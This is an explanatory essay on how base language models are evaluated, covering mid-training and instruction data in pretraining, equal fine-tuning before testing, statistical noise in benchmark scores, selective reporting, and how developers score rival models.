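Ai2 released the checkpoint from after mid-training as the OLMo 2 base model, but it also publishes checkpoints from before mid-training. *How2Everything* (2026) scored both kinds on a benchmark of how-to instructions. The one-billion-parameter model scored 1.59 at the end of its long first stage of training and 6.39 after mid-training on another 50 billion tokens. Post-training lowered the score slightly, to 5.96. The seven-billion-parameter model scored 8.39 at a checkpoint from its own first stage, which is 6.8 points above the smaller model's first-stage checkpoint but 2.0 points above its released base model.

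*Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, found an even larger jump, with GSM8K accuracy rising from 35.3% before mid-training to 83.3% after it. The testers changed the prompt format between the two measurements, which may account for part of the gain, but MMLU also rose by about nine points with five solved examples in the prompt both times. They then mid-trained the conventional models in their comparison on the same data for the same number of tokens. A company can't do this with a competitor's model unless the competitor has released a checkpoint from before mid-training.

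The Chinese video company Bilibili ran a cleaner experiment on a model with 1.9 billion parameters. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs that started from the same checkpoint and differed only in whether instruction data made up 7% of the text in the final phase. With the instruction data, the model scored 51.2 instead of 43.8 on MMLU, 59.6 instead of 42.8 on ARC-Challenge, and 28.9 instead of 12.8 on GSM8K. It scored lower on HellaSwag, with 57.8 instead of 63.2.

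Bilibili later released a full-length model of each kind. The table compares them with Meta's Llama 2 13B, which has about seven times as many parameters, on the four English tests in Bilibili's main results.

| Base model | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index-1.9B-Pure (no instruction data) | 46.2 | 62.6 | 42.0 | 61.1 | 53.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.8 | 76.2 | 58.9 | 75.6 | 66.6 |
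| Index-1.9B (with instruction data) | 52.5 | 80.7 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 69.9 |

One version of Bilibili's small model is 14 points behind Llama and another is 3 points ahead, yet both are base models by the usual definition. Oddly, instruction data raised the HellaSwag score by 18 points here but lowered it in the controlled experiment, and Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. For HellaSwag and ARC, they computed one score from the text of the answers and another from the letters, and reported the higher. The released model may have become good enough at answering by letter that its reported score switched from the text score to the letter score.

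Li and colleagues released both versions so that readers could judge the effect. They note that developers rarely say whether they included instruction data in pretraining, so readers usually can't tell which of the two Index models another developer's base model more closely resembles.

### How much of newer models' lead was practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) named this kind of preparation "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on leaked test questions. The term covers using instruction data and question templates in pretraining, and choosing a data mix by its effect on benchmark scores, as Google did for Gemma and Meta did for Llama 3.

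The researchers tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Developers had begun to mention such practices in their reports in late 2023, so the researchers divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023. They then fitted this formula to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. Scores start to rise above r when log C passes c, and α sets how steeply they rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

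Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same practice data and tested it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. The newer models' lead almost vanished, mainly because the older models gained far more from the practice. Some of them had scored no better than guessing before the practice and gained more than ten points.

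This result alone doesn't prove that practice caused the lead, because models from different years differ in many other ways. The researchers therefore gave some copies of the older models a round of practice and left other copies unchanged. The practiced copies led the others much as newer models had led older ones. When they then fine-tuned both groups, that lead vanished too.

| Comparison | Lead on MMLU | Lead on GSM8K |
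|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer models over older ones, after fine-tuning all of them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over the same models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after fine-tuning both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Changing the question format gave further evidence. With the cloze format, newer models had no significant lead on ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote those tests with lettered options, newer models led by 12 and 11 points, respectively. Switching MMLU from lettered options to cloze cut the lead from about 7 points to less than 1. If newer models had memorized the questions, they should have kept some of their lead in the cloze format, so practice with lettered questions is a better explanation.

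The correction also changed how model families compared. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5, whose developer says it put instruction data into pretraining, easily beat Llama 2 and Pythia at equal compute, and every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU. After fine-tuning, all three families followed almost the same curve. The researchers conclude that it "makes little sense to compare base models at face value".

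That conclusion is right about claims of a better training recipe, but it is too broad for other claims. The lead that disappeared was measured at equal compute. Newer models are often smaller and trained on more text, which makes them cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B, for example, nearly matched Llama 2 70B, which took similar compute to train but has almost nine times as many parameters. A customer would have good reason to prefer the newer model even if its developer had found no better way to use compute.

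The method also has practical limits. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that removing the effect of earlier practice takes a lot of fine-tuning, and many tests have no suitable practice data. If a developer has a large private collection of practice questions, an outsider may not be able to give rival models equivalent preparation. The study covers models from before the second half of 2024, so it can't show how much of the gaps between today's models comes from practice.

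### Giving every model the same practice

Two of the same researchers later turned the correction into a general way to compare models. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied it to 61 base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi families, none with more than 14 billion parameters. The models were tested on 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, that covered language understanding, common sense, general questions, science, mathematics and medicine. Each benchmark had at least 1,000 practice examples.

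The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's practice examples, going through them five times. They repeated this at three learning rates, chose the best version using a separate set of questions, and then ran the real test without solved examples in the prompt. This gave them 1,464 fine-tuned models to compare with the originals.

They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how two benchmarks order each pair of models. It is 1 if they agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if they agree on none. Without fine-tuning, τ averaged 0.52 across all pairs of benchmarks, so two benchmarks typically agreed on about 76% of model pairs. After fine-tuning, it averaged 0.76, or agreement on about 88%. The correlation rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The two mathematics tests are meant to measure similar skills,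 but their correlation was only 0.55 before fine-tuning and 0.84 after.

This is strong evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks. After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and that factor rose with pretraining compute. The evidence that the method can rank models of similar strength is weaker. The largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and most sensible tests will put models that far apart in the right order. The pairs on which benchmarks still disagreed were probably close in strength, and those are the pairs companies usually compare. The researchers also excluded six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as no improvement for more than a fifth of the models, which may have made the method look somewhat more reliable than it is.

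One result could save testers a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues measured the models' bits per byte on Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and research papers from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. For base models, the ranking by this measure before any fine-tuning had an average correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. Held-out text therefore predicted the corrected rankings about as well as the corrected benchmarks predicted one another. For instruction-tuned models the figure was only 0.51, because instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making predictions of ordinary text worse. (The researchers left Gemma out of this part because their software measured its loss unreliably.)

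A company that has worked hard on mid-training could object that equal fine-tuning hides a real achievement, because its model already answers questions well, while a rival's might need more training first. Equal fine-tuning measures a model's potential, but a user who wants to run the checkpoint as it stands needs to know its current ability.

Zhang and colleagues accept the distinction and recommend reporting both scores. They argue that current ability is the wrong basis for choosing a model to develop further, because the model that scores best today may not be best after adaptation. A benchmark close to the intended application is an imperfect alternative, since none will match it exactly and even tests of the same skill rank unadapted models differently. This argument is convincing for base models, which almost everyone trains further before use, but less so for someone who plans to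 use one with only a few-shot prompt.

The bigger practical problem is that many newer benchmarks have no practice set and some commercial providers do not easily allow fine-tuning, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Practice on a single benchmark is also much narrower than the post-training that turns a base model into a product, so good results after practice don't guarantee good results after post-training.

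### Whether a better base model becomes a better finished model

Base models' scores give a better forecast of how the finished models will rank when the prompt suits base models. Luan and colleagues compared the rankings of six Llama 3 base models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, with the rankings of their instruction-tuned versions. They used the six mathematics and reasoning tests on which they had tried out their BOSE prompt, which gives solved examples in a plain layout. The average Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.41 when the base models were given an assistant-style instruction and 0.78 when they were given the BOSE prompt. On average, the rankings agreed on between 10 and 11 of the 15 pairs of models with the instruction, and on about 13 with the BOSE prompt.

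Base scores could distinguish a small Llama from a very large one, a difference that is obvious without a benchmark, but they were much worse at predicting which of two similar models would be better after fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned 16 of its own base checkpoints on identical instruction data and repeated the comparison. The average correlation was 0.07 with the assistant-style instruction and 0.26 with the BOSE prompt. Even with the BOSE prompt, the better of two base checkpoints was also better after fine-tuning only about 63% of the time. On a Chinese version of a grade-school mathematics test, the correlation with that prompt was slightly negative. The checkpoints had only 1 or 2 billion parameters and the tests were hard for them, so chance probably explains part of the disagreement.

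Ai2's results for Olmo 3 are a little more encouraging. Ettinger and colleagues report scores for three successive versions of the mid-training mix, before and after fine-tuning on example answers. The base models averaged 49.7, 50.7 and 53.1, and the fine-tuned models averaged 35.2, 35.3 and 37.3 on a separate set of tests. The order stayed the same, but the second version scored 1 point higher than the first before fine-tuning and only 0.1 points higher after it.

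None of these experiments included the long reinforcement learning that current reasoning models go through. Ivanov covered it indirectly, by comparing finished models with the base models underneath them. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of each one's base model, and looked up the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. He then fitted a linear formula:

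index score = a + b × (loss of the base model) + d × (release date)

The constant d is the yearly improvement that the base model's loss doesn't account for. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives his main result, that at a fixed base loss, open models improve 52% as fast as that group, with an interval of 35% to 75%. He concludes that a cap on loss, as OpenAI has proposed, could at most halve the speed of progress if the same pattern holds for closed models.

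The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in index scores. A base model's loss therefore helps predict the finished model's index score, but only alongside the release date. The estimate hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other writing. It changed more under some harsher checks, such as using models from only one laboratory, but stayed within the error bars.

Nineteen models over 18 months are still not many for separating the effect of lower loss from the effect of a later date, especially because base models were probably improving over the same period. The formula also assumes that a year of other progress adds the same number of points to a weak base model as to a strong one. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, especially if a cap on loss led their developers to put all their effort into post-training.

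The 6.9 points in Ivanov's estimate include every improvement over time other than in base loss, such as better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, as well as any increase in training aimed at the kinds of tests in the index. He didn't give the models equal practice before comparing them, so some of the yearly gain may be the same effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed from older base models. And if some developers published base checkpoints from before mid-training and others from after it, the losses he compared came from different stages of training.

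## Chance differences between scores

Two equally good base models will rarely get the same score, even if they are tested in the same way and neither has had extra training for the test. A test contains only some of the questions it could have contained. A model that writes its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Training also involves chance. A slightly earlier checkpoint from the same run would have scored a little differently, as would a second run with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training).

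### The number of questions

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a benchmark score is roughly how far the score is likely to be from the model's long-run score, which is what it would get on an endless supply of similar questions. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. A score falls within two standard errors of the long-run score about 95% of the time, so the long-run score of a model that gets 80% is probably between about 78% and 82%.

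The gap between two scores includes the errors in both. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √2 times that of a single score, or about 1.6 points, so two equally good models could score 3 points apart by chance. The table gives the same calculation for tests of other sizes, with both models scoring about 80%.

| Test | Questions | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the gap |
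|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A single margin for ties, like the one DeepSeek has used in its tables, can't suit all four tests. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but reading tests often have several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may miss all of them, so the real error is larger than the formula's estimate.

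The standard error covers only chance variation. The gaps between Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU were too large to be due to chance, but which model scored higher depended on the prompting method.

### Comparing two models question by question

The independent calculation overstates the uncertainty in the gap when both models take the same test. If the test happens to contain many easy questions, both scores rise and the gap hardly changes. Only the questions that exactly one model gets right affect the gap. If these make up a share *d* of the test and the gap is small, the standard error of the gap is about √(d ÷ n). With *d* at 10% and 1,319 questions, that is 0.9 points instead of 1.6. The larger figure would be correct if exactly one model were right on 32% of the questions, which is the expected share when two models each score 80% and their mistakes are unrelated.

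Suppose models A and B gave these answers:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 989 | 79 |
| **A wrong** | 53 | 198 |

A scores 81.0% and B scores 79.0%. If the scores are treated as independent, they are 1.3 standard errors apart, and equal models would differ by at least that much about one time in five. McNemar's test, which is paired, uses only the 132 questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. A was correct on 79 of them and B on 53, a difference of 26. If each model were equally likely to be the correct one on each question, the standard error of that difference would be √132, or about 11.5. The difference is therefore 2.3 standard errors, and equal models would differ by at least that much about one time in forty.

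This calculation needs each model's result on every question, which published tables leave out. The two averages aren't enough, because models scoring 81% and 79% could disagree on anywhere from 2% to 40% of the questions. Developers have the question-level results for their own checkpoints. Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026), a set of tools for testing models during development, compares two checkpoints' answers question by question. It also reports each score with its standard error and a minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference that a tester can reliably tell from noise.

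### Sampling the answers

Software can generate a model's answer by taking the most likely token at each step, which is called greedy decoding, or by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. With random draws, the same model's score can vary from one run of the test to the next.

Suppose a model always solves 70% of GSM8K questions, never solves 10%, and has an even chance on each of the rest. Its scores will average 80%, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points between runs. Averaging four answers per question reduces this to 0.3 points, but more answers don't make up for having too few questions. The standard error of 1.1 points includes chance variation in both the model's answers and the choice of questions, and even unlimited answers per question would reduce it only to 0.9.

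Testers also use repeated attempts to calculate pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is right. They usually draw more than *k* answers and estimate the probability from all of them. The RLHF Book's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* notes that drawing more answers makes the estimate more precise, and that the original work drew 200 for *k* up to 100. It adds that sampling more randomly can lower pass@1 while raising pass@100. Two pass@1 scores are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same sampling settings.

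### Neighbouring checkpoints and repeated runs

Training adds noise to scores that asking more questions or sampling more answers can't remove. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured this noise in *Signal and Noise*. They trained ten one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights and ten that differed only in the order of the data, and they also tested checkpoints throughout training. On ARC-Challenge, scores over the last 30 checkpoints covered a range of 1.7 points. A developer could therefore gain or lose up to 1.7 points by choosing a different checkpoint, without changing the training recipe.

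Benchmarks whose scores varied more between the last checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs with different starting weights or data orders (R² was 0.82 and 0.86). A developer can therefore use checkpoints it has already saved to find out which benchmarks are noisy, without a second training run. But a correlation doesn't show that the two kinds of noise are the same size, so variation between checkpoints is only a rough guide to how much a repeated run's score would differ from the first.

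The standard error can completely miss noise between checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues found that BoolQ scores had little statistical uncertainty from the questions but varied a lot between checkpoints. A small change in the weights can shift many answers from yes to no at once, and adding more questions would not reduce that variation.

Someone choosing between two released models will use those exact weights, so they only need to know whether the gap would hold on other questions. A developer who claims to have a better recipe has to show that a new training run would probably come out ahead too, which requires more than one run of each recipe.

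Sharing a seed can make those runs more informative. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested AI agents on improving the recipe for a small language model. Some agents noticed that repeating a recipe with the same seed still changed the loss, because graphics chips don't do their arithmetic in exactly the same way each time, but this variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds. The agents could therefore detect smaller differences with the same amount of compute by comparing two recipes on one seed, much as one might compare two models on the same questions. However, a result from one seed may not hold on others.

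### Which benchmarks separate models

A noisy benchmark can still be useful if good and bad models score far apart on it. Heineman and colleagues therefore divide the spread of scores between models by the noise within a run:

signal-to-noise ratio = ((highest score − lowest score) ÷ mean score) ÷ (standard deviation of the last checkpoints ÷ their mean)

If models trained with similar amounts of compute score between 30 and 42, and the scores of a typical run's last checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.6, the spread between models is about 20 times the spread between checkpoints. This assumes that both sets of scores have the same mean.

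The researchers tested the ratio on a common development decision, choosing between two training datasets. They used models of several sizes trained on each of 25 datasets, and checked how often the small models ranked a pair of datasets in the same order as the one-billion-parameter models. Across benchmarks, the ratio explained about 63% of the variation in this agreement, while spread or noise alone explained little.

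The table gives the ratio for one-billion-parameter models and the share of dataset pairs that 150-million-parameter models ranked correctly. "Usual score" means accuracy or its equivalent. The other columns use the bits per byte of the correct answer.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Pairs ranked correctly, usual score (%) | Pairs ranked correctly, bits per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
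| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 61.8 | 68.3 | 85.3 |
| SQuAD | 23.8 | 29.0 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3 | 95.0 |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3 | 95.7 |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3 | 95.3 |
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0 | 76.7 |

Choosing a dataset by the small models' GSM8K accuracy was slightly worse than choosing at random. Models this small can hardly solve the problems, so their scores are mostly luck. The low ratios for mathematics and code may not apply to large models that solve most of the questions. A high ratio doesn't guarantee correct rankings either, since SQuAD, a reading test, has the second-highest ratio for the usual score but ranked only about 60% of pairs correctly.

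Switching to bits per byte was the most effective of three remedies the researchers tried. It improved the small models' ranking of datasets on 90% of the 30 benchmarks, and on 73% of them it reduced the error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's result. On SQuAD, however, that error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%. A tester using bits per byte to compare different companies' models would also have to worry more about leaked questions, because they affect loss more than accuracy.

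Dropping noisy parts of a benchmark also helped. Ranking datasets by only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios was 2.6 points better than using all 57. The researchers suspect that low ratios indicate bad questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with many labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This evidence is weak, since about seven would be expected to overlap by chance. A subset chosen because it separates one group of models well may work less well on the next group.

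The remaining remedy was to average the scores of a run's last few checkpoints. When the researchers did this for both the small and the large models, the average over all 30 tests ranked 71.3% of pairs correctly, up from 68.9%. Most individual benchmarks changed by less than a point.

### Merging checkpoints and counting several attempts

*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) averages the weights of recent checkpoints instead of their scores. The merged model is used only for testing, and training continues from the original weights. If the noise in each checkpoint were independent, merging five would cut the noise variance to a fifth, but neighbouring checkpoints have much in common, so the real reduction is probably smaller. For written answers, *MaP* also replaces the score from a single attempt with pass@16.

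The researchers, mostly at Ant Group, judged the method by how consistently later checkpoints scored higher than earlier ones, as measured by Kendall's τ. The table gives the average τ over two mathematics tests and two code tests.

| Model | One checkpoint, one attempt | Five merged, one attempt | One checkpoint, pass@16 | Five merged, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.635 | 0.786 | 0.710 | 0.799 |
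| 4B | 0.640 | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.779 |
| 8B | 0.652 | 0.733 | 0.722 | 0.808 |

(The paper prints 0.562 for the 1B model with pass@16, but the four results it lists average 0.710.)

With both changes, about 90% of checkpoint pairs were in the expected order, up from about 82%. Part of that improvement is automatic, because successive merged models can share most of their checkpoints, so their scores will move together even if the merged score is no better at measuring ability. Merging more checkpoints doesn't always help. In a separate comparison on 14 tests, the average τ rose from 0.32 without merging to 0.49 with four checkpoints and 0.58 with eight, then fell to 0.51 with twelve.

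Most of the gain from pass@16 over greedy decoding seems to come from measuring whether the model can find the answer at all. Wang and colleagues credit pass@16 with reducing sampling noise, but their pass@1 score was already an average of 16 attempts per problem, so it had much less sampling noise than a single attempt. Its average τ over the four written tests was still only 0.54, compared with 0.49 for greedy decoding and 0.65 for pass@16. On hard problems, pass@16 from 16 attempts can even be noisier than pass@1. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16, so the result is close to a coin toss.

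Pass@k is unsuitable for multiple-choice questions because a model that guesses among four options has about a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. MaP keeps the usual scoring for those tests.

A better check of the method is whether it predicts which models will be best after further training. Wang and colleagues trained 12 small models in different ways, then gave them all the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reversed half the pairs ranked by greedy decoding, so those earlier scores had no predictive value. It reversed only 15 of the 66 pairs (23%) ranked by pass@16. That is a large improvement, although 12 small models from one laboratory are a narrow test.

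An outsider can merge checkpoints only if the developer releases intermediate ones, as Ai2 did in November 2026 for the five small base models in *Introducing Olmicro*. Merging often improves a model as well as making its score steadier, so comparing one company's merged checkpoint with another's single checkpoint would be unfair.

### Choosing the best of several scores

Developers often have several scores to choose from. They may test ten checkpoints, try five prompts (base models are sensitive to the prompt), or run twenty benchmarks and announce only half of the results. Even when all the options are equally good, chance tends to inflate the highest score.

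Suppose every option has the same true score and chance moves each measured score independently, with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best score will exceed the true one by these amounts:

| Options tried | Average bonus for the best (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.9 |

If a company tests ten checkpoints of its own model and one of an equally good rival, then reports its best score, it can expect to lead by 1.5 points. It will come out ahead 10 times in 11, because each of the 11 scores is equally likely to be the highest. Real checkpoints are tested on the same questions and share much of their training, so their scores vary less independently and the expected lead is smaller.

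Choosing which benchmarks to report has a similar effect. Two equal models will each lead on about ten of 20 benchmarks, so either company could publish a table of only its wins. If the benchmarks are independent, a given company has about a 40% chance of leading by at least two standard errors on at least one benchmark.

Some of the advantage from choosing a checkpoint can be real, because one set of weights may be slightly better than its neighbours. To measure how much is real, a developer can choose the checkpoint using half the questions and report its score on the other half, which removes the gain from chance but keeps any real advantage. The developer's model still gets a selection step that the rival didn't, so a claim about recipes would need the same number of tries for both models.

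### A 0.9-point gap on PreTrainBench

PreTrainBench, published in December 2026, compares AI agents by the base models they train. Two agents averaged 35.6 and 34.7 over three runs each. This 0.9-point gap could be due to chance if each agent's scores vary widely between runs. Repeating runs is good practice, and *PostTrainBench* (2026), an earlier benchmark in which agents post-train models, also ran its leading agents three times and reported the standard deviation across runs.

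With three runs per agent, the standard error of the gap between two agents' mean scores is the standard deviation between runs multiplied by √(2/3). Estimates of that standard deviation are unreliable with so few runs, which is why the usual 95% test requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors instead of 2.

| Standard deviation between runs | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
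| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

The 0.9-point gap would pass only if the standard deviation between an agent's runs were about 0.4 points or less. Heineman and colleagues found a 1.7-point range on ARC-Challenge among the last 30 checkpoints of training, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. An average over several benchmarks should vary less, but an agent may also choose different data or settings each time it starts again, which adds variation that neighbouring checkpoints don't have.

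Even if all three runs by one agent beat all three by the other, that would be weak evidence of a real difference, because equal agents would produce such a split one time in ten. The agent with 35.6 has a slightly better average, but this doesn't support a claim that it is better at training base models. If the standard deviation between runs were 1 point, each agent would need about 20 runs to give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.9 points.

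## How developers test their own base models against named rivals

A table of base-model results usually has one column for the developer's own model and several for its rivals. The developer knows exactly how it got its own model's scores, but it may have taken the rivals' scores from other companies' reports or run those tests itself. That choice can affect which model appears to win.

### Where a rival's score comes from

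The easiest method is to copy the score from the rival's own report. This is also the only way to include a base model that its owner has not released. But each company chooses its own prompt and scoring rule, so the two scores may measure different things, as they did when Google compared Gemini Ultra's MMLU score with GPT-4's. Copying tends to favour whichever company worked harder on its prompts.

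A developer can download a rival's weights and run the tests itself. For its 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek tested all the base models in one internal framework with the same settings, and it treated scores no more than 0.3 points apart as equivalent. DeepSeek also says that changes to the framework had slightly altered the scores of its previous model, so even one company's scores from different months may not be comparable.

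Rerunning rival models removes differences in prompts, but the developer still supplies the prompts. The table compares DeepSeek's results for two such models with the scores Alibaba and Meta had published for them.

| Base model | GSM8K, tested by DeepSeek | GSM8K, from the model's own developer | MATH, tested by DeepSeek | MATH, from the model's own developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
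| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.3 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83.5 | 89.0 | 49.0 | 53.8 |

Both rivals scored 3 to 8 points lower on each test when DeepSeek ran it than in the figures Alibaba and Meta published. DeepSeek-V3 ranks first on both tests in DeepSeek's figures. With the rivals' own figures, Qwen leads on both tests, and Llama ties with DeepSeek-V3 on GSM8K under the 0.3-point rule. This doesn't mean that DeepSeek did anything wrong. Alibaba and Meta may have used prompts that suited their models, and DeepSeek-V3 might have gained from those prompts too. But a reader who saw only DeepSeek's table would not know that the ranking was in doubt.

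Scores must also be very close to count as a tie under the 0.3-point rule. On GSM8K, 0.3 points is four questions. Meta's report gives Llama's score of 89.0 a 95% margin of 1.7 points either way, calculated from the number of questions alone.

In that 2024 report, Meta used a more generous rule for rivals. It tested other companies' base models itself where it could, then took the higher of its own result and the published score, as long as the published score came from comparable or more conservative settings. This protects a rival from an unsuitable prompt or a bug in Meta's software. Because the rival gets two chances and Llama only one, a lead for Llama is more convincing under this rule than under either of the others. The rule only works for models that Meta could run, though. Meta couldn't rerun the models it considered comparable to its largest one, so it left out that model's category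 averages.

ByteDance's table for Seed-OSS gives both its own test scores for a rival and the scores published by the rival's developer. Qwen 2.5 32B has a GSM8K score of 87.5 from ByteDance's test, followed by Alibaba's 92.9 in brackets. ByteDance's model scored about 90, so it beats Qwen on ByteDance's figure but not on Alibaba's. Printing both scores takes almost no effort, and it seems the best practice of the four. A large gap between them may mean that the developer's harness doesn't suit the rival, or that the rival's developer used an unusually favourable prompt.

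The developer also chooses which rivals to include, but it may have few options. Raschka notes in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that the report on Trinity Large, an open model from the American company Arcee AI, shows its base model performing almost identically to GLM-4.5's. He guesses that the comparison used an older rival because many companies now release only their fine-tuned models. A new base model may therefore look close to the frontier because stronger ones aren't available to test.

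### What goes into an internal suite

Public benchmarks are convenient for these tables but risky for making decisions, because their questions leak into training data. Microsoft AI found copies of nearly every benchmark on GitHub, often in many places and with solutions. In its experiments, data meant to improve coding also raised scores on questions about obscure facts, which suggests that the code repositories contained the answers.

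The company excludes all content on Hugging Face and its mirror sites from its training data. It also searches all its sources for passages that resemble test questions, using 20-grams and a similarity threshold of 80%. It calls these methods effective but imperfect, and it relies on private tests for everyday decisions.

Microsoft AI has nearly 40 internal tests, all scored by how well the model predicts the text. For coding, it uses Microsoft's own code, proposed changes to that code, and records of people working with earlier AI models. It paid outside firms for worked solutions to advanced mathematics problems and graduate-level science problems, and for hard trivia questions. Some other tests use text from public forums and databases, after the company removes anything that overlaps with its training data. Because typical losses (prediction errors) differ greatly between tests, the company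 first adjusts for scale by comparing each result with a fixed reference model's, then gives every test in a category equal weight.

Private tests also let the company avoid some silly problems with public ones. In MBPP, for example, the shared prompt and the problem statements use different line endings, one Unix and the other Windows, so a model's score can depend on how often its training data mixed the two.

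The drawback is that outsiders can't inspect the questions. Records of conversations with earlier Microsoft models, for example, deserve inspection because those models wrote part of the text, and a new Microsoft model might predict their phrasing better than a rival would. Microsoft AI left these records out of its published comparison, but a company that wanted to make its own model look better could include such text without anyone noticing.

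Ai2 built OlmoBaseEval, its test suite for Olmo 3, mostly from public benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues grouped tests that tend to rank models in the same order, so that a skill with many benchmarks would not dominate the results. They also made an easier version for small experimental models. Where these models would otherwise score near chance, it measures the probability they give to the correct answer. This lets developers choose between data mixes before training a large model.

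The team held back a few tests, including MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), LBPP (Python problems) and a set of mathematics questions from DeepMind. It never used them to choose data or settings, so they give a fairer idea of whether the improvements carry over to other tests.

### How a recipe adapts to its tests

Holding tests back matters because a developer uses an internal suite repeatedly. Microsoft AI's researchers test each proposed change to the recipe on their suite, a process that fits their report's subtitle, "Building a Hill-Climbing Machine". If a change helps, they add it to the recipe, and the next proposal has to beat the new recipe.

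Choosing changes by their score on an internal test can favour the developer's own model even if nobody trains on the test text. Suppose a developer tries 20 changes, none of which makes the model better at code in general. Each one raises or lowers the loss on the developer's code test by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.0005 bits per byte. If the developer keeps only the changes that lower the loss, the loss falls by about 0.0002 on average per change tried. If the effects add up, the model's loss on that test is about 0.004 lower after all 20, although the model is no better on other code.

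A rival doesn't get this benefit, because its developer never saw the test. Unlike the lucky scores that come from picking the best of several checkpoints, the gain is a real improvement on the test text, so it will remain if the test is repeated and disappear only on different text.

Using many tests reduces the problem, since a change is less likely to suit all of them by accident. Checking a change at several model sizes also helps. Magic's narrowest tests cover subjects such as the documentation of one software tool. As a further precaution, it writes new ones for each generation of models and runs them once. The ones in its September 2026 announcement were a week old. A held-back test also loses its value gradually, because every time a developer looks at the result and changes something, the test becomes part of development.

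### MAI-Base-1 and its rivals

In June 2026 Microsoft AI used four of its private tests to compare MAI-Base-1, the base model for its MAI-Thinking-1, with other companies' models. The code test was the source code of the software it uses to train models. Outside firms supplied the other three tests. The figures are in bits per byte, and the parameter counts include only those active for each token.

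| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Code | Question answering | Science and engineering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 0.2401 | 0.4344 | 0.3939 | 0.3788 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 35 | 0.2441 | 0.4421 | 0.3978 | 0.3844 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 | 0.2478 | 0.4459 | 0.4038 | 0.3853 |
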